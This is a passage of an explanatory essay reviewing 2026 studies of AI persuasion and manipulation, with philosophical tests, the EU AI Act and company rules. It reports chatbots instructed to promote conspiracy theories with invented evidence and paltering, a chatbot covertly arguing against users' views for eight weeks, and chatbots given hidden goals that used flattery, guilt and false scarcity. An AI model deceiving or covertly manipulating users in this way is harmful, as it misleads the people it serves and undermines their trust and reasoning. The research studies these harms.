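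Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) therefore tested a chatbot against newer theories in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. Soon after the attempt to kill Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, they recruited a total of 1,514 American adults who believed conspiracy theories about one of these events. Some talked to the chatbot about the theories, some read a sheet of fifteen facts, and some discussed with an AI whether cats or dogs make better companions. New Atlas reports that the chatbot could counter these theories too, although investigators still knew little about what had happened. It said when there was too little information to draw a conclusion.

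*Just the Facts* (2026) removed the chatbot's instruction to persuade and had it simply supply relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief in the conspiracy theories still fell by 11.6 points, with no detectable loss of effect compared with the original instructions.

In all these experiments, however, the chatbot was on the side of the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, put it on both sides. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned each of them a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, with these results:

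| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief: arguing for | Change in belief: arguing against | False claims: arguing for | False claims: arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the model argued for falsehoods about as effectively as it argued against them. People who heard the case for a conspiracy even rated the arguments as stronger and the chatbot as more collaborative. This is evidence against Aristotle's claim that true positions are naturally easier to argue persuasively, at least when one side is allowed to lie.

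The third experiment is more encouraging. Instructing the model to be accurate removed almost two-thirds of its ability to spread conspiracy theories and did not detectably reduce its ability to debunk them. This was partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it had begun to set out the facts.

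When the model forbidden to make false statements did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It chose suggestive facts and left out the context that would have made them harmless. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and it is how Daphne misled Charles about the shop. A rule against false statements therefore gives the truth some advantage, but it doesn't stop a persuader from misleading people.

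The truth had other advantages that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory changed their rating by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Correction also reversed the effect of the conversations in favour of a conspiracy. The researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief then fell by 19 points, to about six points below where it had started.

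The correction was the closest these experiments came to the open debate Aristotle had in mind. The debate was unequal, though, because the true claims came last and the researchers had just told people not to trust the other side.

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Among people who heard the case against the theory, the share willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. The case for the theory raised the share willing to post in support by less than nine points with each of the four models tested. People may be more cautious about what they say in public because being wrong there can damage their reputation.

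Those four models behaved very differently, although all were allowed to invent evidence. When told to argue for a conspiracy theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, so belief in it fell by 14 points. The other three mostly followed the instruction. In arguments for conspiracies, 41% of the claims by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were false, compared with 89% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, yet Claude raised belief by 23 points and Gemini by 16. The models differ in many other ways, so we can't infer that telling fewer lies made Claude more convincing, but a persuader evidently can do well without lying most of the time.

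In these experiments, persuasive success tracked truth most closely when an instruction or the way a company had built its model restrained the persuader. Listeners did much less to protect themselves than these restraints did.

### Beating champion debaters

A skilled persuader can serve either side, so it matters how skilled chatbots have become. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But a conversation has advantages over an advertisement, so a fairer comparison is with people who are good at conversation.

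*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that made that comparison, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The people being persuaded were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The table shows how far each group moved opinion on British policy issues, compared with a conversation about something else.

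| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write replies of 54 words, while the AI answered almost instantly with nearly 300 words. When the researchers made the AI write about as much as the debaters at about the same speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

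The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The proportion of false claims listeners heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their conversation partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were as closely associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. This is hard to reconcile with Aristotle's optimism, because people in a fast conversation about unfamiliar statistics seem barely able to tell true claims from false ones.

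It is less clear why the number of claims matters. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations that their data can't separate. Each claim may add some weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener finds convincing. In both cases, the listener is thinking about the content. But people may also take the peripheral route and treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

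The number of claims can't be all that matters. In *Just the Facts*, a chatbot told to be brief wrote half as much and made a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss in how effectively it debunked conspiracy theories. Perhaps a few good facts are enough to counter a specific false belief, whereas opinions about policy rest on many considerations.

In the last experiment, an AI competed with professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity before. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average donation by 21p, and the canvassers increased it by 7p.

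Most of the change in opinion had disappeared five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People forget good arguments too, so this doesn't mean the original changes were irrational. According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions fade faster when people have thought less about them. If the AI had simply overwhelmed its listeners, we might expect its effect to fade faster than the human persuaders' did, but at least as large a share of it remained.

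### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most of these conversations, the persuader argued openly for one side. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum were more worried about influence that people don't notice, and a chatbot that someone uses every day for other purposes seems ideal for exerting it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this directly. They randomly gave 3,160 people one of three things:

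- a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, for eight weeks
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone to sit through an open attempt to persuade them.

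Tadepalli (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* from the lack of evidence that AI persuasion is working outside experiments, even though any campaign or intelligence agency can now use it.

Persuaders also seem to gain very little by hiding their aim. *Just the Facts* reports that belief in conspiracy theories still fell by 9.1 points when people were warned that the AI would try to persuade them, which was not detectably less than without the warning. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not change how persuasive it was, even though most people believed the label.

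This should reduce the fear that a chatbot could secretly rewrite our political opinions, but it doesn't remove the worry about hidden influence. The covert chatbot argued only when the policy came up, and most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, so it contained much more argument. It also came after the eight weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had less time to fade. Because of these differences, the experiment can't show how much the secrecy mattered.

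People also already had a view on the policy, and may be easier to influence when they don't have one. Some of the research reviewed in *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) suggests that chatbots can steer what people buy without people reliably noticing. A shopper who asks a chatbot for a good kettle has no settled opinion to defend, and is asking it to do part of the choosing. Hidden influence can also work without argument, as when a chatbot leaves a product off a list or, like some companion apps, gives the user a reason to keep talking.

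Even a one-point effect could decide a close vote if a popular chatbot had that effect on all its users. The people in the covert group might also have a complaint, whether or not they changed their minds, because the assistant seemed to be helping them while it was working against one of their opinions. Deceiving people about what their assistant is doing seems wrong even if it achieves nothing, as does a guilt trip that fails.

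### Manipulative methods and their effects

If an attempt at manipulation can be wrong without succeeding, it makes sense to measure the attempt and its success separately. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason, a definition that draws on both Noggle and the hidden-influence view. On their account, the process of manipulation is always harmful because it doesn't respect the person's ability to deliberate, whether or not it also leads to a harmful outcome.

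The nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third of them turned over cards that made a one-sided case. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a hidden goal. For half of these people, the researchers told the model to pursue the goal with particular manipulative techniques. For the other half, they specified no techniques and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. Afterwards, people could act on their opinion, for example by signing what they thought was a real petition or giving up part of their payment.

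Another AI model then searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the replies written under instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% of those written without them. Yet the two versions of the model did not differ detectably in how often they changed people's opinions about policy or got them to act.

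The results were more mixed in the other tasks. In the investment task, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening opinions that people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing opinions or getting people to invest. In the health task, it was better at reversing opinions. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative techniques doesn't reliably predict how much influence it has.

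Some techniques may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other people. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

The version without manipulative instructions still concealed its goal and gave people only one side of the case, so the comparison doesn't show that honest persuasion works just as well as manipulation. On Breakey's view, that can be manipulation even if everything it said was true. Conversely, using one of the eight techniques may not be manipulative, since fear may be a fitting response to a dangerous investment.

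### Is it rational to believe a persuasive chatbot?

Suppose a chatbot gives someone good arguments for lowering taxes, and they change their mind. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna considers whether their new opinion is less rational than if they had reached it some other way. He sets aside lies and malicious users, and asks about companies or campaigns that endorse a conclusion and use AI to give people real arguments for it. He treats the people behind the technology as the persuaders, because he doubts that AI systems have intentions.

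McKenna quickly dismisses the simplest version of the worry, that nobody should be persuaded by a machine at all, because a good argument is evidence and rational people respond to evidence.

A better version starts from the fact that we often can't check an argument ourselves. When someone cites figures on taxes and growth, most of us have to decide whether to trust that person to report them fairly. Some philosophers think such trust depends on a relationship between people, which a chatbot can't have. McKenna replies that humans also lie and make mistakes, so we have no special reason to distrust AI unless it is much less reliable than humans.

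Perhaps beliefs that come from a chatbot are merely *less* rational than others. McKenna asks what the alternative would be. Few people can work out most questions alone, and any value in doing so is probably a kind of understanding rather than rationality. If we ask other people instead, the comparison depends on whom we ask. On the fall of the Gaddafi regime in Libya, a chatbot is a worse source than a trustworthy friend who knows a great deal about it, but a better one than an untrustworthy friend who knows very little.

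This is a good reply to the claim that AI is a worse source than people in general. But the recent experiments suggest comparing versions of the same model, because its accuracy can depend on whether someone has told it to inform or to persuade, and on how they told it. A version built to be as persuasive as possible may be a worse source than another version of the same chatbot.

McKenna could answer that rationality depends on how well people respond to the evidence they have. If they have no sign that the chatbot is careless with facts, they are unlucky rather than irrational, like the religious voters who believed Jones. That seems right, but less so for people who know that the chatbot is trying to persuade them. They should ask how it selected its evidence, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge does. The warning in *Just the Facts* made no detectable difference, which suggests that many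 people don't ask this. Failing to ask did them little harm when the chatbot was debunking conspiracy theories, because it was mostly telling the truth, but it would harm them more if the chatbot were promoting those theories.

McKenna is more worried about what happens to public debate. He compares AI persuaders with the Sophists of ancient Greece, whom people remember, perhaps unfairly, as arguers for hire. We all depend on others for most of the arguments we consider, and we do better when these include good arguments on every side. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, and they could fill this "marketplace of arguments" with far more arguments than anyone else could produce. Almost everyone might then see a lopsided selection, even if each person responded rationally to the arguments they saw.

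GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories shows how this could happen. The refusal left one side of those disputes without an advocate, which is welcome when that side is false. But a company can also influence which side of an argument about taxes its model will present well, and people are much less likely to agree on which side that should be.

### What a change of attitude cannot show

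Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Nearly all the experiments measure whether people changed their minds, and we can learn much less from them about whether anyone inspected the reasons. Two people who each move ten points towards a policy look the same in the results, even if one found a flaw in their old view and the other was too tired to keep arguing.

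Attitude ratings do not reliably predict what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues report that such effects can be uncorrelated with effects on attitudes, and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to act politically.

One participant in the conspiracy experiments shows how little we can learn from a rating. This person initially put the chance that the government controls people's behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft at 49%. GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, and the figure rose to 99%. After a second conversation explaining that aircraft trails are condensation and rebutting the false claims, it fell to 10%.

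This person may have responded well to reasons throughout, believing what seemed to be strong evidence and giving it up when they learned it was false. Or they may have agreed with whichever chatbot had spoken last. To find out, researchers could ask people which claims convinced them, then retract only those claims for some people and only irrelevant ones for others. People who had been following the evidence should change their minds only if the claims that convinced them are retracted.

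## Tests and rules for telling persuasion from manipulation

Regulators and chatbot companies have to decide what to forbid before philosophers agree on what manipulation is. A test for manipulation could still be useful if it got most cases right and people could apply it. A speed limit, for example, makes roads safer without defining dangerous driving. It catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but we accept this because the police can measure speed.

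The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes several philosophers who take this practical attitude. Anne Barnhill suggests finding the feature of an influence that prompted the accusation and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. We could then ask whether a surgeon may choose the survival figure because of its effect on the patient, without settling whether the choice was manipulative. This works well for a single case, but anyone who writes a rule has to pick the suspicious features in advance, and the rival views of manipulation differ on which features those are. If Cohen is right that manipulation has no sharp boundary, any yes-or-no rule will also be somewhat arbitrary near the line, as a speed limit is.

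The feature that people most often pick is that the persuader couldn't afford to be open about the influence.

### Would it survive disclosure?

Breakey's "sunlight test", which Anna failed by hiding facts from Bob, combines two questions that can have different answers. One is whether the influence would still work if the target knew about it, and the other is whether the target would accept it. A surprise party depends on secrecy, but most people are glad afterwards that their friends kept the secret. A guilt trip may work even when the target recognizes it and resents it.

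The test works well in some familiar cases. The historian could hardly write in his preface that he left out a bribe because readers would make too much of it. If a surgeon said, "I'm telling you the survival rate because it makes people more likely to agree," most patients would ask for the mortality rate. The picture of damaged lungs passes, since smokers know that its makers want to frighten them. But the adolescents who press their friend to smoke also pass the first question, because they are hiding nothing.

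Political theorists have proposed similar tests for governments. In 1980 Robert Goodin suggested asking whether an interference is deceptive and whether it goes against the presumed will of the people it affects. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. Because this test includes the word "unwilling", its result depends on the government's character, and some governments are willing to defend very manipulative policies.

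### The atheist who quotes Scripture

In *Power and persuasion*, Keith Dowding offers a different kind of test, requiring that persuaders appeal only to reasons they accept themselves. He adds a condition about the persuader's intentions, and grants that both requirements are strict and that perhaps no actual discussion fully meets them.

Suppose an atheist wants her religious neighbour to support a law that would keep fertiliser out of the local river. She could make her case in several ways:

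- "God put us on earth to look after it, as Genesis tells us."
- "I don't believe in Genesis, but you do, and it says that people should look after the earth."
- She could read the verse aloud and say nothing about what she believes.

Dowding's rule condemns all three, because the verse gives her no reason to protect the river. That seems right about the first, in which she pretends to share her neighbour's faith, as Jones did with his voters, but wrong about the second. Crooked Timber's *Using reasons you don't believe* (2004) defends arguments of that kind and asks what could be manipulative about them. It faults the crass or duplicitous way some people make them, not the speaker's disbelief. The legal theorist Larry Solum advised unbelievers who argue this way to disown the premise or state it conditionally. By that standard, the third version is acceptable only if the neighbour already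 knows she is an atheist.

John Rawls called this sort of argument "reasoning from conjecture". Micah Schwartzman develops it as a way for liberals to reason with citizens whose worldview they reject, and answers the objection that it is insincere. He also considers whether an outsider has the authority to say what someone else's beliefs imply. This is a difficulty for the atheist, because the same book of the Bible also tells people to fill the earth and subdue it, and her neighbour may know better than she does how the two verses fit together. If she knows about the second verse and doesn't mention it, she is honest about her own beliefs but is still selecting the evidence.

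Gregory Whitfield asks how general a shared reason can be under Dowding's rule. One could defend the rule by saying that the atheist and her neighbour both think people should live up to their convictions. But if such a general reason is enough, the rule excludes almost nothing. Jones, for example, also agrees with his voters that people should vote for candidates they trust. Whitfield also asks what happens when a speaker has many reasons and the audience shares only some of them. A speaker who may pick any of the shared ones still has a lot of room for strategy.

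### Suitable reasons and honest testimony

Dowding and Alexandra Oprea have since replaced the original conditions with two weaker ones, which are meant to cover public policy as well as conversation. They hold that an influence is free of manipulation if and only if it meets both:

1. **Suitable Reasons.** The persuader regards the reasons she gives as supporting the claim or choice, even if she has other reasons against it.
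2. **Testimonial Honesty.** The persuader intends to give relevant and truthful information, and not to hide information that bears on her intentions.

A recovering alcoholic can meet the first condition when she recommends beer from a small local brewery over beer from a large company. She thinks supporting small breweries is a good reason to choose their beer, although in her own case a stronger reason rules out drinking any. The reasons don't have to be good. Someone who urges a friend to get vaccinated because none of her vaccinated friends has caught Covid is using weak evidence, but if she finds it convincing, she isn't manipulating anyone.

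The case of James, who argued his cousin Jacques out of his faith so that Jacques would kill himself and James would inherit his money, shows why the first condition is needed. James believed his arguments against God's existence, so he may have met the second condition, but he failed the first because he didn't think God's non-existence was a reason for Jacques to kill himself. A company that advertises junk food as nutritious gives customers a reason that would be suitable if it were true, but it fails the second condition because it knows the claim is false.

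Dowding and Oprea apply the conditions to messages from governments. The British tax office once added a sentence to its letters to late payers saying, truthfully, that nine out of ten people pay on time. The addition raised the payment rate by 4.5%. To decide whether this was manipulative, Dowding and Oprea would ask whether the officials responsible think other people's punctuality is a reason to pay. In Australia, gamblers who saw a summary of their own betting, with losses in red, bet 7.6% less. The officials behind that summary would need to believe that the figures were accurate and relevant. Under these conditions, both messages could easily count as non-manipulative.

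Like Noggle's account, the two conditions make manipulation depend on the persuader's own beliefs, so a sincere fanatic who terrifies a town does not count as a manipulator under them either. Dowding and Oprea are content with this result because it lets them blame whoever invented a false rumour and excuse those who innocently passed it on.

It is less clear that the new conditions help the atheist, although Dowding and Oprea mean them to allow reasoning from conjecture. The recovering alcoholic thinks her reason is a good one that something else outweighs, but the atheist doesn't think a verse from Genesis supports the law at all. She meets the first condition only if we take her to be arguing for a narrower claim, that her neighbour's faith gives him a reason to support the law. She does think the verse supports that claim. Reading her this way amounts to Solum's advice, because she asserts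 the narrower claim when she states the premise conditionally.

### Measuring manipulation by embarrassment

Many influences don't come with a stated reason. Planners sometimes plant trees closer together before a sharp bend, because this makes drivers slow down without thinking about it. Nobody tells the drivers anything, so Dowding and Oprea say that such influences fail the honesty condition and are generally manipulative, though often only slightly. Telling people about an influence can remove even this slight manipulation. Singapore presumes that people consent to donate their organs unless they opt out, but it writes to citizens and permanent residents over 21 about the policy, which makes the default more like an open recommendation.

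For cases where the persuader says nothing, Dowding and Oprea propose a hypothetical disclosure test. We imagine how she would explain the influence if she meant to be honest and relevant. A cafeteria might say it puts fruit at eye level because people tend to choose what they see there and it wants them to eat well. A supermarket might have to say that the products at eye level come from the companies that paid most for the space. The more embarrassed the persuader would be to make such a statement, the more manipulative the influence. We can also ask how the target would react to it. People who agree with the cafeteria's aim probably wouldn't feel manipulated, but the supermarket's customers might.

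Dowding and Oprea apply the same standard to governments and businesses. If it is troubling for a public cafeteria to put salad at eye level, it should also be troubling for a private one to put its most profitable cakes there. They also compare each nudge with its likely alternative, so a government that took over shelf space that would otherwise go to the highest bidder could reduce total manipulation. They think the acceptable amount of manipulation depends on how much the people affected care about autonomy compared with welfare, which may differ between countries such as Sweden and the United States.

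However, embarrassment is an unreliable test. A shameless salesman would happily explain his tricks. A shy man might be mortified to admit that he chose a restaurant for its candlelight, and a tactful host would find it hard to explain that she mentioned football to stop her guest talking about his divorce. The target's reaction is a better guide because it depends less on how easily the persuader is embarrassed. But the guest may be embarrassed by the host's explanation and still be grateful for what she did, so we should ask whether the target would object to the influence itself, not whether hearing about it would be unpleasant.

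### Pressure in the open

Manipulation is harder to identify with these tests when the pressure is open. Suppose Mike told his daughter Janice, "I'm going to tell you how frightened we'll be until you feel too guilty to go to Brazil." He would have disclosed everything, and she might still cancel her holiday. Under the Suitable Reasons condition, this counts as manipulation if, as Barnhill stipulates, Mike thinks that so much guilt is unwarranted. The condition doesn't cover Mark, the bad cook who threatens to hurt himself unless his wife eats her lunch. If he means it, he has told her the truth and given her what he considers an excellent reason to eat.

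One could conclude that Mark's fault is something other than manipulation, such as blackmail. A rule-maker who agreed could write a separate rule against emotional threats. But if a company required only that its chatbot be open about its aims, the chatbot could tell users it would keep pleading until they stayed, and then do so, without breaking the rule.

### Influences that work anyway

Some influences have the same effect whether or not people know about them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a record for doctors of which treatments someone would want if they became too ill to say. The researchers set a default and told some participants about it before they chose. They told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The default still affected what people chose.

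Loewenstein and colleagues thought this result might reassure critics, because a default that still works after disclosure doesn't depend on deceit. But it also suggests that disclosure does little to protect people who would rather not be influenced. Which reading is right depends on why the default still worked. Some participants may have taken it for sensible advice, as Levy would expect. Others may have had no strong preference, and others may have been unable to resist its effect, just as someone who knows that a social media feed is designed to make her angry can still get angry.

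Labels on AI-written messages raise the same problem. In the experiment that Hedrih describes, policy messages moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average. Labelling the messages made no detectable difference to this effect, even though more than nine in ten people who read the label believed it. This doesn't necessarily show poor judgement, because an argument for a policy is no worse for coming from a machine. People could learn from the label who had written the message, but not the writer's aim or which facts had been left out.

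### Exposing a chatbot's tactics

A more informative disclosure had a much larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 American adults ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot had a hidden and harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions, and could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery and false scarcity.

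About half the participants had an ordinary conversation with the chatbot. After its third reply, the others saw a warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply had a tag beneath it identifying the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. They could click on the reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve.

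| | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the chatbot's aim (0–100 scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Trust that it had good intentions (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Rating of its advice as biased (1–7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Rise in confidence in one's own belief (0–100 scale) | 11.2 | 10.7 |

The disclosures reduced the chatbot's influence by 78%, although most people did not confront it. In about 40% of their messages, they carried on the conversation. Challenges to the chatbot's statements were about six times as common as challenges to its motives. Disclosure also lowered people's intention to act on the advice, though by less than it lowered their opinion of the chatbot.

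The study doesn't show whether the disclosures helped people judge the advice better or just made them suspicious of all of it. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so suspicion of all advice would have produced the same result. A useful next experiment would put the same warning on an honest chatbot. If people then rejected good advice as well, the interface's protection would have a serious drawback. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier research in which disclosure backfired. Some people gave biased advice too much weight after the adviser admitted a conflict of interest, and some felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

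It would also be hard to use this interface on a real product. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to plan a tactic before writing each reply, and the tags came from that plan. A company that wanted to hide its chatbot's manipulation wouldn't supply the plan. When two of Smith and colleagues labelled the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other (their kappa scores ran from 0.35 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A language model given the same task hardly agreed with them, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11. If trained people disagree this much about replies they know to come from a manipulative chatbot, a rule that requires companies to label manipulation will be difficult to enforce.

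### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act avoids part of this problem by attending to consequences as well as methods. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI system if three things are true of it:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
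- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A companion ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

The first two conditions largely reflect the view that manipulation is hidden from reason or bypasses it. The law doesn't require intent to distort behaviour, since the effect is enough, which fits Pepp and colleagues' proposal to judge systems by what they do. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban add that a system may fall under it even if it learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it to. They describe lawful persuasion as transparent and respectful of autonomy, and allow it to appeal to emotions as well as reason.

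The requirement of significant harm leaves a lot of manipulation legal. In one of the guidelines' examples, a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people live more healthily and quit habits such as smoking. The Commission thinks the ban doesn't cover this, because the discomfort of quitting isn't significant harm. Yet the chatbot's influence clearly bypasses reason, and Renzo would object to it however much the smokers wanted to quit. The ban probably doesn't cover a companion app that keeps someone talking for another minute and a half either, unless the extra minutes add up to significant harm. This may be sensible for a law with heavy fines, but it means that an AI system can be legal and still manipulate people.

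Sunstein's proposed right against manipulation is broader in the range of practices it addresses. According to the Stanford entry, he applies it to deepfakes, nudges, social pressure and "sludge", which means discouraging people from doing something, such as cancelling a subscription, by making it needlessly difficult. He has described an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection, which again puts him close to the view that manipulation bypasses reason. But his proposal is also narrower, because he wants the legal right to cover only manipulation that is a proper target for regulation. In earlier work he compared some manipulation with theft and recommended starting with bans on particular practices, since a general ban would be vague and too broad. A company that tricks people into paying a hidden fee would be an obvious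 target, but a father who guilt-trips his daughter would not, even though what he did may be worse.

### What companies ask of their chatbots

AI companies can set stricter rules for their own products than a law can set for everyone. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest when this is accurate and relevant, but may not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency. These rules combine the bypassing view with something like Noggle's idea that an emotion should fit the situation. The constitution also includes a disclosure test as a warning sign of manipulation, not a definition of it. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably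 gone wrong.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant from steering users to pursue its own agenda. They count psychological manipulation, selective emphasis and the concealment of relevant facts as ways of steering. Of all these rules, they come closest to Breakey's view, because they cover manipulation by leaving out true facts.

Both companies still let their models write persuasively for a user who asks for it. Anthropic's honesty rules cover Claude's sincere assertions, which don't include a persuasive essay that a user requested. The Model Spec permits one-sided political writing but not political manipulation aimed at particular people or groups. A user who asks for a one-sided speech knows it is one-sided, so it doesn't manipulate them, but their audience may not know. Rules about how an assistant treats its users therefore do little to protect the people those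 users persuade.

### One adviser with very many listeners

Even an assistant that never manipulates anyone has to decide how readily to share its opinions. Suppose a user asks whether vaccines cause autism. An assistant that replied "some people think so, and others disagree" would mislead the user about the very strong evidence that they don't. It would also treat the user somewhat as David treated Rebecca, the waitress he decided not to discuss vaccines with. If the user asks whether abortion is wrong, an assistant that argued for its own answer would be more like Alice, who gave Bertha her opinion without being asked. Anthropic's constitution makes roughly this distinction. Under it, Claude should say plainly what the evidence shows when the evidence is clear, but give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones.

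Many questions fall in between. Economists have studied the effects of minimum wages for decades, and an assistant may have good grounds for thinking that a particular increase would eliminate few jobs. If it says so and explains why, the user learns something and can disagree. Listing arguments on both sides without saying which are stronger leaves the user to weigh them, which they may lack the time and training to do. On Scanlon's view of autonomy, people may rely on a judgement they have good reason to trust. So an assistant can respect autonomy while giving its judgement, provided it shows its grounds and mentions the evidence on the other side.

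An opinion that would be harmless from a teacher could reduce the variety of views in a whole country if a hundred million people heard it from the same assistant, even if they all found the reasons convincing and nobody was manipulated. Students whose economics teacher is slightly too confident about the minimum wage will meet other teachers who are wrong in other directions. But people who put the question to the same assistant will all get the same slant, and someone who asks a friend for a second opinion may hear the assistant's answer again.

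This is a good argument for reticence, but reticence has effects on the same scale. An assistant that treats a question as open tells a hundred million people that it is open. Whoever decides which questions are settled therefore has considerable influence, whatever the assistant says about the others. Breakey warns that an authority that sets out to suppress falsehoods may come to suppress true claims it considers misleading, and then politically unwelcome ones. A company that decides what its assistant will discuss could do the same without intending to.

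Companies can reduce this risk by publishing their rules, so that outsiders can object to where the companies draw the line between settled and contested questions. Published rules are also an actual disclosure rather than a hypothetical one, though few users will read them, and they describe only what the company wants its assistant to do. Researchers can test what the assistant actually does by asking it the same question many times, posing as users with different politics, and comparing the answers. No single user could make this comparison, because each sees only one conversation.
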